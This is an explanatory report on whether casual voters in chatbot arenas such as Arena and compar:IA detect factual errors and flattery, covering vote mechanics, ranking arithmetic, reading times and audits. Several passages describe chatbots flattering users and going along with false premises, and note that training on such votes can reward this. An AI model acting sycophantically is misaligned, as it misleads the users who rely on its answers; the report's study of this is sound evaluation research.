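# Whether casual voters who compare chatbot answers can detect factual errors and flattery

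## How blind pairwise voting works and what voters are asked to judge

An arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the largest, Arena, in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena and took its current name in January 2026. Arena uses the votes to rank AI models publicly, and leading AI developers widely cite the ranking. Such a ranking can reward accuracy only to the extent that voters notice errors. Voters may not notice that an answer is false, or that it merely agrees with or praises them. How likely they are to miss either depends partly on what the site asks them to do.

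### One battle

A visitor who wrongly believes that Albert Einstein failed maths at school might type in a question asking why he did. The site sends the question to two models and shows their answers side by side, without naming the models. According to answer A, the story is a myth and Einstein excelled at maths from an early age. According to answer B, rigid German schooling did not suit such an original mind, and the question is very perceptive. The visitor reads as much of each answer as they like, then votes by clicking.

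Each comparison is called a battle. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' own account of the site, describes four choices: A is better, B is better, "tie" and "both are bad". A vote for A or B is a decisive vote. Visitors who cannot decide may keep chatting with both models until they can, but the average battle up to January 2024 had only 1.3 rounds of prompt and answer, so most people voted after the first. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

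Hiding the models' names guards against brand loyalty, but it also stops voters from giving more credence to a model with a good record, which a sensible reader might do. Chiang and colleagues paired models unevenly on the site, favouring pairs whose order was still uncertain. Such pairs tend to be similar in strength, so voters see close contests more often than obvious mismatches.

Arena never asks visitors which answer is true. At the launch in May 2023, it invited them to vote for the model they thought was better. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* now tells them to vote on "which response you prefer", and its *How It Works* tells them to decide which answer "best fits your needs". The founders deliberately asked only for a comparison and left the criteria to the voter. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that it would be hard to get so many users to apply the same grading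 rubric. In the slides for their 2024 conference talk, they named human satisfaction as the ultimate metric.

Casual voters are free to take "better" to mean "more accurate", and many presumably do care about truth, but no one tells them to check. By contrast, the graduate students who re-labelled 160 battles for Arena's founders were explicitly told to use a search engine. Voters who do want to check get little help. In February 2026 Arena was testing a "Verify Claims" button that has several other models check the statements in an answer, but only in direct chat, where visitors talk to one model and do not vote.

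### Who votes

These visitors are casual voters who are unpaid, untrained and anonymous. In return, they get free use of models that may otherwise cost money. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, and acknowledged that this could bias the results. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. English accounted for 77% of the conversations.

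The crowd has since grown much larger. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 note to users. Those figures cover the whole platform, which also compares images, video and code. The text ranking alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). The founders' guess about who votes may therefore be out of date; the company's list now includes students, developers and "everyday users". It is hard to know whether this change makes voters better or worse at catching errors. An enthusiast has probably learned that chatbots make things up, which a newcomer may not have, but neither is likely to know much about the tax rule or drug interaction in front of them.

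### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into one score per model with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking things that people have only compared two at a time. Its assumption is that each AI model has a single fixed strength, and that the gap between two strengths determines how often one beats the other. On the scale that Arena uses, where R stands for a model's score, the formula is:

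P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If two models have equal scores, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. In the November 2026 ranking, the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points, and the tenth, a version of Claude Opus 4.7, had 1,501. The 26-point gap gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.065)), or about 0.54, so the formula predicts that the top model would win about 54 of 100 battles between them.

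A program finds the scores that make the whole record of votes most probable. The order of the battles has no effect. That was one reason Arena gave up its original Elo system, the chess rating that changes after each game, in December 2023. A given version of an AI model mostly stays the same, unlike a chess player, who improves with time. Arena's version of the Bradley-Terry model counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side.

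Voters can reject two false answers at once only by choosing "Both are bad", but that vote may count the same as a tie. Early scoring code, quoted by a participant in the forum thread *Human level representation?*, gives each model half a point in either case. Under that rule, a voter who notices the same false claim in both answers has the same effect on the ranking as one who finds both answers excellent.

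The ranking calculation does not use voters' reasons. The worked example in *Arena-Rank*, which introduced LMArena's published ranking software, loads three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. An extension adds measurements of length and formatting for a correction known as style control. A factual error therefore lowers a model's score only if it changes somebody's vote.

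More votes do not fix this. A large sample averages out random noise, such as a misplaced click or one reader's odd taste. But if nearly everyone misses the same sort of error, nine million votes will very precisely measure the preferences of people who miss it. The narrow confidence intervals around the scores won't reveal the problem, because they reflect only the uncertainty from having a finite number of votes.

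### Three things to miss

The Einstein question can go wrong in three ways, and they make different demands on the person reading.

The simplest is a factual error, which is a claim that reliable sources show to be false. A claim here is a single statement that someone could check on its own. An answer that says Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity contains a factual error, because he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect. To notice the error, a voter must already know the fact, look it up, or see something that arouses suspicion. The side-by-side layout sometimes arouses that suspicion. If two answers give different reasons for the prize, at least one must be wrong or incomplete, and an attentive voter can tell this without knowing any physics. If both answers make the same mistake, the comparison doesn't help, and it may even reassure the voter because two apparently independent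 sources agree.

Agreement with a false premise is harder. A false premise is a mistaken belief that the user states or assumes in the prompt, here that Einstein failed maths. Arena gave more than 80 models nonsensical premises in a test called BullshitBench, which it described in March 2026, and rates of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. Models may respond differently to ordinary misconceptions, which are less extreme, but given that range, many battles on questions with false premises should pair an answer that objects with one that goes along.

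Voters may struggle to spot a false premise even when one answer corrects it and the other accepts it, because they usually wrote the premise themselves. Someone who asks when Einstein won the Nobel Prize knows that they don't know and reads both answers with an open mind, but someone who asks why he failed maths already believes that he did. If they check the answers against memory, the correct one will seem wrong. To notice the problem, they have to consider that they might be mistaken, on the word of one anonymous chatbot, while another agrees with them. A voter who lacks knowledge may do no better than chance at picking the true answer, and one with a false belief could do a good deal worse.

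Playing along with a false premise is often sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. But the model may instead have absorbed the same myth from its training data, and the voter sees the same text either way. Flattery is the part of sycophancy that consists of praise for the user or the user's work, such as the remark about a perceptive question in the example. Enthusiasm for a weak business plan or a bad poem would be more consequential.

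Flattery can be entirely free of factual errors. Nobody can look up whether "Your poem is moving" is true. Arena's own factuality ranking, which combines votes with automated fact-checking, checks only claims that are objective, unambiguous and verifiable on the web. That covers the US president's age but not whether the president is doing a good job, and it excludes most praise. Einstein's marks have a correct answer, but the poem can at best be judged by a competent and disinterested reader, and the poet is not disinterested. Praise is also the easiest of the three to see on the page, though the voter may not notice that the work did not earn it.

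### Not noticing and not minding

A vote for answer B doesn't show that the visitor missed the myth. They might have noticed that the two answers conflicted and guessed wrong about which to trust. Or they might have recognised the myth and still thought B was the better read, which would be reasonable if they had asked for a bedtime story about young Einstein. Similarly, people can see through praise and still enjoy it.

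A vote for answer A doesn't show that the voter noticed an error in answer B, since the voter may have preferred A for being shorter. If the two answers are equally appealing and only one is correct, the correct one will get about half of the votes that aren't ties, even if no voter notices the error in the other.

A little algebra shows how much the totals leave open. The quantity of interest is the detection rate, the share of cases in which a voter notices an error, or unwarranted agreement, that is present; call it d. Let m be the share of those noticing who mind enough to vote against the faulty answer, and let everyone else split evenly. The correct answer then wins a share of

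dm + (1 − dm) / 2 = (1 + dm) / 2

of the decisive votes. If it wins 60%, dm must be 0.2. That result fits a crowd in which everybody notices the error and one person in five minds. It fits equally well a crowd in which one person in five notices and all of those mind. Votes alone give the product of the two numbers and never either one separately. And this is the favourable case, since it assumes that the two answers are otherwise equally attractive and that those who do not notice have no leaning. Believers in a false premise do have a leaning, against the correction.

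If voters do not notice errors, a fact-checking button or a prompt to slow down might change their votes. If they notice errors but do not mind them, better information will not change their votes, and the dispute is over whether a ranking should reflect what people like or what is accurate. To tell which is true, a researcher has to know in advance which answer contains the fault and ask voters about it directly instead of inferring their reasons from their votes.

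### What depends on the votes

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, observed that investors were using Arena's scores to judge billions of dollars of spending. Arena also shares some of its users' feedback with model developers, and in June 2025 LMArena told its community that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

Whether voters can detect factual errors and flattery matters more widely because developers use similar judgements in training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that chat models often go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The people who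 compare answers for training are often paid and work from written guidelines, so they may detect faults at a different rate from casual voters. But if they prefer a confident falsehood or a compliment, whether because they miss the fault or do not mind it, training pushes the chatbot towards producing more such answers.

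## What people ask, and how many votes could turn on a fact

Accuracy can decide a battle only if one answer is less accurate than the other. How often that happens depends partly on what people ask. A model has more chances to make factual errors when it answers a question about tax law than when it writes a sonnet.

### The mix of prompts

Chiang and colleagues used software to group similar prompts from Arena and found 600 topic clusters, including poetry, coding, maths and medical queries. The largest held only about 1% of prompts. This makes the prompts look more varied than they are, because the clusters are narrow. Basic Python, SQL queries and C++ threading each got their own cluster, though all are programming. *Arena Explorer* (Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2025) merged clusters like these into broad groups, using about 52,000 English prompts from mid-2024. The three largest groups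 were programming, creative writing, and puzzles and maths. The boundaries between groups are still somewhat arbitrary, since prompts about AI split off from programming and formed a separate group when the team measured similarity differently.

For summer 2025, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* put coding at 26% of new prompts, creative writing at 12% and maths at 7%. The categories overlap, and 37% of prompts also counted as "hard". A language model assigned these labels. In a small test, it caught only about 60% of the prompts that at least two of four stronger models had marked as hard, so the true share may be closer to half. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. About a quarter were on easy prompts, meaning single English prompts that involved no code or maths and that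 Arena's labels did not mark as complex or as problem-solving.

The subject also affects how far apart two answers are likely to be in quality. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topic clusters. A newer version of GPT-4, rather than voters, judged the answers. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 58% on travel itineraries and 53% on film recommendations. With 30 prompts each, the travel and film results are hard to distinguish from chance. The gap between programming and the other two topics is roughly what one would expect, since a game has to run, but two quite different lists of films can both be good.

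A newer comparison suggests the same. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level in the general ranking, with 1,460 and 1,465 points. In a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users, they had 1,545 and 1,440. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that 105-point gap means Opus would win about 65% of battles between them. The expert ranking changes both the questions and the people judging the answers, so it is unclear which change explains the wider gap. Hard questions and expert judges tend to go together. Scale Labs, which runs another arena, found that over half of the prompts that legal and medical professionals wrote about their own fields were highly difficult. The people best able to catch errors may therefore be asking questions on which errors are harder to spot.

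### How many claims there are to check

In 2026 Arena had AI agents check more than two million claims from a random sample of about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles, where the models can look things up on the web. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of text battles and 88% of search battles. Answers averaged about 5 claims in text battles, of which 87% were true, and nearly 10 in search battles, of which 89% were true. Accuracy varied slightly by field and was highest in maths and lowest in legal and government tasks.

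Most of these claims probably do not come from simple factual questions. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) classed only 19.3% of prompts as requests to look up a fact, even though that arena is for search. The rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or guidance. Answers to such prompts can still contain facts, as a speech about the Moon landing would. In *WildClaims*, Joko and Amirshahi (2025) found claims worth checking in real ChatGPT conversations even where the user wanted creative writing. When voters compare answers to prompts like these, they may not be thinking about accuracy at all.

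The totals depend heavily on what counts as a claim. Joko and Amirshahi estimate that 18% to 51% of conversations contain claims worth checking, depending on the method, and 76% do on the loosest reading. They extracted about 16 claims of all kinds per message, three times Arena's average for text. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports factual claims in only 12 of 50 responses, though 9 of those 12 contained at least one error.

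Arena's count also misses many mistakes. It covers only claims that can be checked on the web, so it probably leaves out bugs in programs and errors in reasoning about the user's own situation. The text figures under-represent questions about current events, because Arena automatically sends prompts that seem to need the web to the search arena.

### The arithmetic of noticing

Arena's averages allow a rough estimate of how often accuracy could decide a vote. What follows is an illustrative calculation, not a published finding.

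Suppose every answer in a text battle contains five claims, and each claim has an 87% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is 0.87^5, or about 0.50, so about half of all answers contain at least one factual error. The chance that exactly one of the two answers in a battle contains an error is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is also about half. The same calculation for search battles uses ten claims per answer, each with an 89% chance of being true.

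| | Text battles | Search battles |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one error | 50% | 69% |
| Battles with an error in one answer only | 50% | 43% |
| Battles with errors in both answers | 25% | 47% |
| Battles with no errors | 25% | 10% |

Search makes each claim slightly more likely to be true, but answers written with search contain so many more claims that fewer of them are error-free. In nearly half of search battles, both answers contain errors, and a voter who cares about accuracy has to decide which errors are worse.

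About a quarter of text battles contain no checkable claims. If the 50% applies only to the rest, then only one of the two answers has an error in about 38% of all text battles.

Now take a battle of that kind in which the voter picks a winner. Let d be the detection rate, and suppose that everyone who notices the error votes against it. The others go by style, which here means everything except accuracy, such as length, layout or tone. Let s be the share of these unnoticed cases in which style favours the wrong answer. The error-free answer then wins a share of

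d + (1 − d)(1 − s)

of the votes. If one voter in five notices the error and style favours the wrong answer in 65% of the remaining cases, the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35, or 48%. The correct answer loses slightly more often than it wins, even though a fifth of voters saw the error and all of them voted against it.

The error-free answer wins a majority if d, the share of errors voters catch, is greater than 1 − 1/(2s), where s is the share of unnoticed cases in which style favours the wrong answer. With s at 0.65, voters must catch more than about 23% of errors. With s at 0.8, they must catch more than 37.5%. If style favours neither side, any detection is enough. These thresholds count only voters who both notice an error and mind it. If only half of those who notice it mind, about 46% must notice it to reach the 23% threshold.

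Style could easily lead voters to the wrong answer, because longer answers have more chances to contain an error. Suppose one answer makes three claims and the other eight, all with the same 87% chance of being true. When only one of the two contains an error, it is the longer one about 80% of the time. Voters who notice no errors and choose the longer answer three times out of four would pick the wrong answer in about 65% of these cases. Arena also says that a long answer full of facts may seem comprehensive and win the vote while introducing errors.

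The detection rate could greatly affect the ranking. For example, a model that never makes a factual error might face one that makes at least one in half of its answers, with s still at 0.65. When both answers are correct, each model wins half the time. If voters catch a fifth of the errors, the error-free model wins 49% of all battles, so its accuracy gives it no advantage. If they catch half, it wins about 59%, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 points on Arena's scale, more than twice the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

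### How well the assumptions hold

One error in an answer can lead to others. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 wrongly stated that 9677 is not a prime number, then supported this with a second false claim, that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) When the researchers asked separately, GPT-4 correctly rejected 13 as a factor, so the first mistake had led to the second. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) likewise reports that a run of errors lowers the accuracy of what follows in the same answer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) proposes that errors may also accumulate in long answers because a model that has used up its most reliable knowledge has to add less certain details.

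If errors cluster, fewer answers contain any. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on persuasive chatbots, allows a rough check. Its 1,448 conversations contained about nine claims each, and 95.7% of the claims were rated accurate. If errors were independent and evenly spread, about 68% of conversations would have had no inaccurate claims. In fact, 75% had none, though part of the difference may be because the number of claims varied between conversations.

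Bunching on that scale would barely change the estimate for arenas. It would cut the share of text answers with an error from 50% to about 40%, but the share of battles with an error in just one answer would fall only from 50% to 48%, because fewer battles would have errors in both answers.

A bigger factor is that both answers respond to the same prompt. Both models are likely to get a hard question wrong and an easy one right. Suppose that half of prompts are easy, with errors in 20% of answers, and half are hard, with errors in 80%. Half of all answers still contain an error, but only 32% of battles have an error in just one answer. We don't know how much difficulty varies across real prompts, but it clearly does vary. In the persuasion experiment, accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 99.3% across the 60 issues that people discussed.

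Many of the errors are also minor or debatable. Of the 545 claims that *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* counts as inaccurate, 284 scored exactly 50 out of 100, which was the cutoff. Most of the false statements reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* were plausible, including numbers that were slightly off, invented titles by real authors and dubious statistics that even reputable sources repeat. If every false claim mattered, exactly one answer would contain an error that matters in 50% of Arena's text battles with claims. That share falls to 41% if only half of the false claims matter, and to 22% if only a fifth do.

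After allowing for battles with no checkable claims, between 16% and 38% of text battles could be decided by a factual error, and fewer if the two models tend to make errors on the same prompts. Even the low end would be about 1.5 million of the 9.2 million votes in the text ranking. Not all of those votes pick a winner. In the period that Chen and colleagues studied, 64% did, 19% were ties and 17% were "both are bad".

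Some prompts have no right answer. The graduate students who re-labelled battles for Chiang and colleagues disagreed in 10% to 20% of cases, mostly for this reason. An answer to such a prompt can still contain a false claim, but the claim may have little to do with which answer is better. In the formula, a voter who notices the claim but sensibly overlooks it counts as not having noticed it.

A single detection rate also hides large differences between people. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes a user with expert knowledge of Italian comics who kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. Two other users picked the option with the most mistakes. Another, who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, dismissed correct replies as propaganda. The formula doesn't account for that last user, because it assumes that people who miss an error are swayed only by style.

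## How long voters take and how closely they read

A voter can miss an error because they don't know the fact or because they never read the sentence containing the error. The time voters take limits how much they can read or look up before voting.

### Time to read and time to check

The graduate students who re-labelled battles for Arena's founders checked the answers with a search engine. Chiang and colleagues report that this took 3 to 5 minutes per battle on average.

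Reading alone takes a fair share of that. Up to January 2024, the average answer on the site was 269 tokens long, a token being the word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit. Assume that a token is about three quarters of an English word and that an adult reads 240 words a minute. Reading two average answers then takes

2 × 269 × 0.75 / 240 ≈ 1.7 minutes,

or about 100 seconds. If the students had answers of average length, they had roughly 80 to 200 seconds left for looking things up. Text battles in Arena's 2026 sample contained about ten claims each, counting both answers. With that many claims, the students would have had 8 to 20 seconds for each, so even they probably picked which ones to check.

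This estimate is rough, since people don't read code the way they read prose, and many languages need more tokens per word than English. Reading time also grows with the length of the answers, and a pair of 500-token answers takes more than three minutes to read.

Voters don't have to read every answer in full to vote sensibly. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia needs only one word from each answer, but if they stop reading at "Canberra", a false date in the third paragraph can't affect their vote.

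### What is known about voting times

Surge AI claims that arena voters "spend two seconds skimming, then click their favorite". A person reading 240 words a minute would read eight words in that time. The company gives no timing data, and it has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells a paid alternative, human evaluation of AI models. It reviewed 500 votes and disputed many of them, but this doesn't show that the voters were quick, since people can also vote badly after reading for longer.

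No chat arena appears to have published how long its voters take. The public log of Arena votes up to August 2024, which Chen and colleagues analysed, has one timestamp per battle, so it doesn't show how long the answers were on screen before the vote. The gap between two votes from the same person would set an upper limit on the time spent on the second, but the log identifies people by network address, which a whole office or school may share, so two votes from one address may come from different people.

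The closest thing to a published voting time comes from an arena for programmers. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that suggests two ways to continue the user's code, one above the other. Users accept a suggestion with a keyboard shortcut, which counts as a vote. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, and the median vote came 7 seconds after the suggestions appeared. Chi and colleagues take this delay as a sign that users considered both suggestions.

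*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, uses only the votes for the second suggestion, because people may accept the first after barely looking at the second. The 7-second figure is also for a few lines of code in a program the voter is already writing, so it is weak evidence of how people compare two long answers on tax law.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that the median visitor to compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French Ministry of Culture, waited 26 seconds for the slower of the two answers to finish. This is only indirect evidence of reading time. Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so visitors could read during the wait, but they could also do something else. Someone who clicks two seconds after the answers finish may therefore have been reading for about half a minute.

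Some votes may take only two seconds, but there is no evidence that this is typical. The typical time for chat arenas is unknown.

### Which parts people read

The time paid readers take is better documented. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to choose the better of two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Casual voters have no employer to satisfy, so probably few of them take that long.

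Even people who are paid to read answers skip parts of them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to compare pairs of answers. Each word was blurred until the participant moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long. The answers were only about 140 words each, and the instructions said to read both carefully, but participants still skipped the later parts disproportionately. In 54% of trials they reread something, most often the answer they ended up choosing. Having to uncover text with a mouse is tedious and may have encouraged skipping, but arena voters have less reason than these participants to read to the end.

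Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, found much the same with ordinary, unblurred text. They used webcams to estimate where paid workers were looking as they questioned two chatbots side by side. The workers concentrated on the early part of the answers, and the longer an answer was, the more slowly they moved beyond its opening. Some read steadily to the end and some barely read at all, even after the researchers dropped 24 of the 83 workers for poor data. Webcam tracking is imprecise. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds and ask at least three questions per topic, so the study doesn't measure how long people would choose to spend.

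People seem to read long answers less closely. In interviews for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), several annotators who had compared answers about code admitted that they sometimes skimmed the longest ones and relied on rules of thumb. If casual voters do the same, they are much less likely to notice an error in the last paragraph of a long answer than one in the first line. Errors may also be more common in the last paragraph, if they build up over a long answer.

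A voter can look at an error and still choose the answer that contains it. A participant in de Langis and colleagues' study was comparing answers to a question about flavourings for beef patties. One answer included the claim that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. The participant lingered on that phrase, then chose that answer.

Reading time is hard to interpret because a voter may spend longer on an answer out of either enjoyment or doubt. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) reports laboratory recordings in which people spent slightly longer on the answers they rejected, perhaps because they had noticed a fault. In De Langis and colleagues' study, participants went back more often to the answers they preferred.

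Close reading also doesn't help much if the reader has nothing to compare the text with. Chang and colleagues deliberately offered topics that people had probably heard of but did not know well, and they note that popular models' answers seldom contain errors obvious to such readers. AI models given only the text predicted the workers' choices correctly 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the mouse and gaze recordings raised this to 64%.

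### Screening out careless votes

An arena can't ensure that voters read the answers, but it can discard votes cast too quickly. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this in October 2026. The researchers had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then invited people at a machine-learning conference in San Francisco, and others online, to compare the chatbots in blind battles. They counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. If most votes from one browser failed that test, they discarded all votes from that browser. They also removed votes they considered noisy.

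Of 1,685 ordinary votes, 1,291 (77%) passed all the filters. At most 23% came too soon for the voter to have read both answers, and probably fewer, since some failed for other reasons. In a second round later that month, 1,319 of 1,444 votes (91%) passed. This is the best evidence against the two-second claim, but the arena was small and its voters were unusual. People at a machine-learning conference know that chatbots make things up, and some may have felt that they were helping colleagues.

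Checking an answer also takes much longer than reading it. By the estimate above, 100 seconds would be enough to read two average answers from 2024, but a voter who spent all of it reading would have no time left to use a search engine. Some voters may not even have read the answers, because the measured time includes time spent on other things, such as answering an email. Among the decisive votes that passed, the longer answer still won 72%.

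Huang and colleagues also included battles in which one of the two answers was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of these 102 attention checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. This shows that they were paying attention and trying to choose sensibly, but not that they could catch a factual error. Someone who asks about bread can reject an answer about football after one line, but would need to know something about baking to notice a false temperature in a fluent answer about bread. A test of whether voters catch factual errors would need answers that are on topic, well written and wrong.

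The checks do help estimate how many people click at random. Zhao, Rush and Goyal examined how such voters could affect a ranking in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (December 2024). They called these voters apathetic, meaning that they come for the free chatbots and have no particular reason to vote carefully. The researchers took 55,000 published Arena votes, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models they followed moved five places, one from 39th to 34th and the other from 36th to 41st, while the third stayed 21st. When 1% were random, only one of the three moved, by two places.

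Zhao and colleagues could not estimate the share of apathetic voters, but the attention checks give a rough idea for one crowd. Someone who picks answers at random will pass about half of the checks, so two failures in 102 suggest about four careless votes, or 4%. The six failures in the second round suggest about 7%. The numbers are small, and a large public site could easily have a higher share of careless votes.

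Random votes may matter less than the simulation suggests, however. Suppose that one answer would win a share p of the votes from people who are paying attention, and that a share r of all voters click at random. The answer then wins

(1 − r)p + r/2

of all votes. With r at 10%, an answer that deserves 60% gets 59%. It still wins, just by less. The shifts of five places arose in a fairly small set of votes spread over 64 models, where chance can easily reorder neighbours. Arena's text ranking rests on far more votes, so random ones disturb it less.

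Voters who skim are a bigger problem than voters who choose at random. A person who glances at both answers and picks the one that looks more thorough adds a bias that more votes do not remove. Such a voter would also pass almost any attention check that relies on spotting an off-topic answer.

Zhao and colleagues add that apathetic votes are hard to find afterwards because they look just like honest differences of taste. They suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's. Arena's early data averaged fewer than three votes per user, so most people would not have a ranking to compare.

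### The same words, shown at once

Compar:IA accidentally tested whether voters judge answers purely by reading them. If they do, visitors shown the same text should on average rate it the same, regardless of how it appeared on the screen.

From March 2026 the site saved money by storing models' answers to opening prompts, keeping up to the five most recent for each model and prompt. When another visitor typed the same prompt and was assigned the same model, the software randomly either requested a fresh answer, which appeared bit by bit as the model wrote it, or replayed a stored one. The developers had added pauses to make replays look like live writing, but a bug made them too brief. The median replay filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh answer to the same prompts. Visitors did not know which model they were reading, and the random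 choice did not depend on who they were or what they had asked.

Replayed answers won 22% of the 474 decisive votes in which they competed against a fresh answer. When Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4.

The stored answers might have been worse, so the researchers also compared votes on the same text in both forms. They found 265 texts that had received decisive votes from different visitors both when streamed, meaning that the text appeared as the model wrote it, and when replayed from storage. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when streamed and 29% when replayed.

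Compar:IA also lets voters attach labels to their choice. For the same text, voters were about 23 percentage points less likely to call a replay "complete" and 12 points more likely to call it "superficial", relative to the answer beside it. They were also 7 points more likely to call it "incorrect" (standard error about 2), which is a large gap for a label with an overall rate of only about 6%.

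Showing a text faster does not make it less accurate. Answers that go out of date, such as today's date, are exceptions, but leaving out time-sensitive prompts hardly changed the effect on votes. So at least some voters who clicked "incorrect" were reacting to something other than a false statement. To measure its detection rate, an arena would have to count both how often voters call wrong answers incorrect and how often they call right answers incorrect, since a voter who labels answers "incorrect" on a vague impression will sometimes be right by luck.

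The experiment does not show that voters cannot recognise errors. Only prompts that several people had typed word for word could trigger a replay, and many of these were trivial questions, such as the capital of France. The ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the answers in the lottery. Modern models rarely get such questions wrong, so there were probably few errors to find, and nobody counted how many voters caught. Many visitors were students, and some were probably typing a prompt their teacher had set and had little reason to care about the result.

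The labels are also optional, and voters choose them when they vote. Someone who already disliked an answer may have clicked "incorrect" to justify the vote, without believing that any sentence in it was false. Chen and colleagues make this point too. They suggest using answers whose accuracy the researchers already know, and asking people how likely a specific claim is to be true before asking which answer they prefer.

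It is also unclear why replays lost. Voters may value work that they can see being done and think an instant answer looks canned. They may also read text more closely when it appears at a manageable pace, and skim it when it appears all at once. The penalty was 48 points for answers of more than 1,500 characters and 19 points for those under 300, which fits the second explanation, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish that length made the difference. Among 324,029 conversations in which both answers were fresh, an answer that took longer than usual for its length won no more often.

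Most battles in other arenas pair two streamed answers, so this flaw probably has little effect on their rankings. But voters readily described a difference in delivery as a difference in content, which is worrying.

### Stricter voters or closer readers

Voters might be getting better at spotting chatbots' mistakes with practice. The public was less familiar with these mistakes in early 2023 than a year later, and someone who has been fooled a few times may read more suspiciously.

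The 1.26 million Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analysed allow a partial test, because the models being compared did not change from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose for each of the fourteen pairs that voters compared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

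Harder questions do not seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. A change in who was voting does not seem to explain it either. Votes from the same network address became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023.

However, the ranking of the models held steady. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and that share showed no trend during 2024.

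Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple rule. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let r be the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r.

The researchers say their data cannot distinguish higher standards from closer reading, since either could lead a voter to reject an answer they would once have accepted. For example, a voter who accepts anything above 6 out of 10 would accept the better of two answers if they rated it 6.5. A year later, they might reject it because they now expect a 7. Or they might keep the same threshold but read more closely, find a mistake and lower their rating to 5.5.

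The stronger model did not start winning more often, which weakly suggests that voters did not become much better at spotting errors. The evidence is weak because "stronger" here means only that a model won more votes, and such a model may not make fewer errors. Voters who read more closely might also have found faults in both answers and rejected the pair. The log contains no text from the prompts or answers, so nobody can check whether the answers that voters rejected in 2024 were more often false.

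## Audits that re-check the votes

To find out whether voters rejected false answers, someone has to keep the text of the battles and check the answers again. Arena's founders did this for 160 battles, Surge AI for 500 votes, and Arena, in July 2026, for about 170,000 battles. None published a detection rate, though Arena probably has the data to calculate one.

### The founders' 160 battles

Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then the top model on the site, and one of two much weaker models, Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students, whom the paper calls experts, re-labelled the battles without knowing which model had written which answer. They checked the facts and then chose the answer they preferred, so their labels don't necessarily show which answer was more accurate.

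Voters agreed with the experts in 72.8% to 83.1% of battles. The two experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of the Llama battles and 79.4% of the GPT-3.5 battles. Chiang and colleagues estimated that voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and attributed most of this gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They still judged the votes to be of decent quality.

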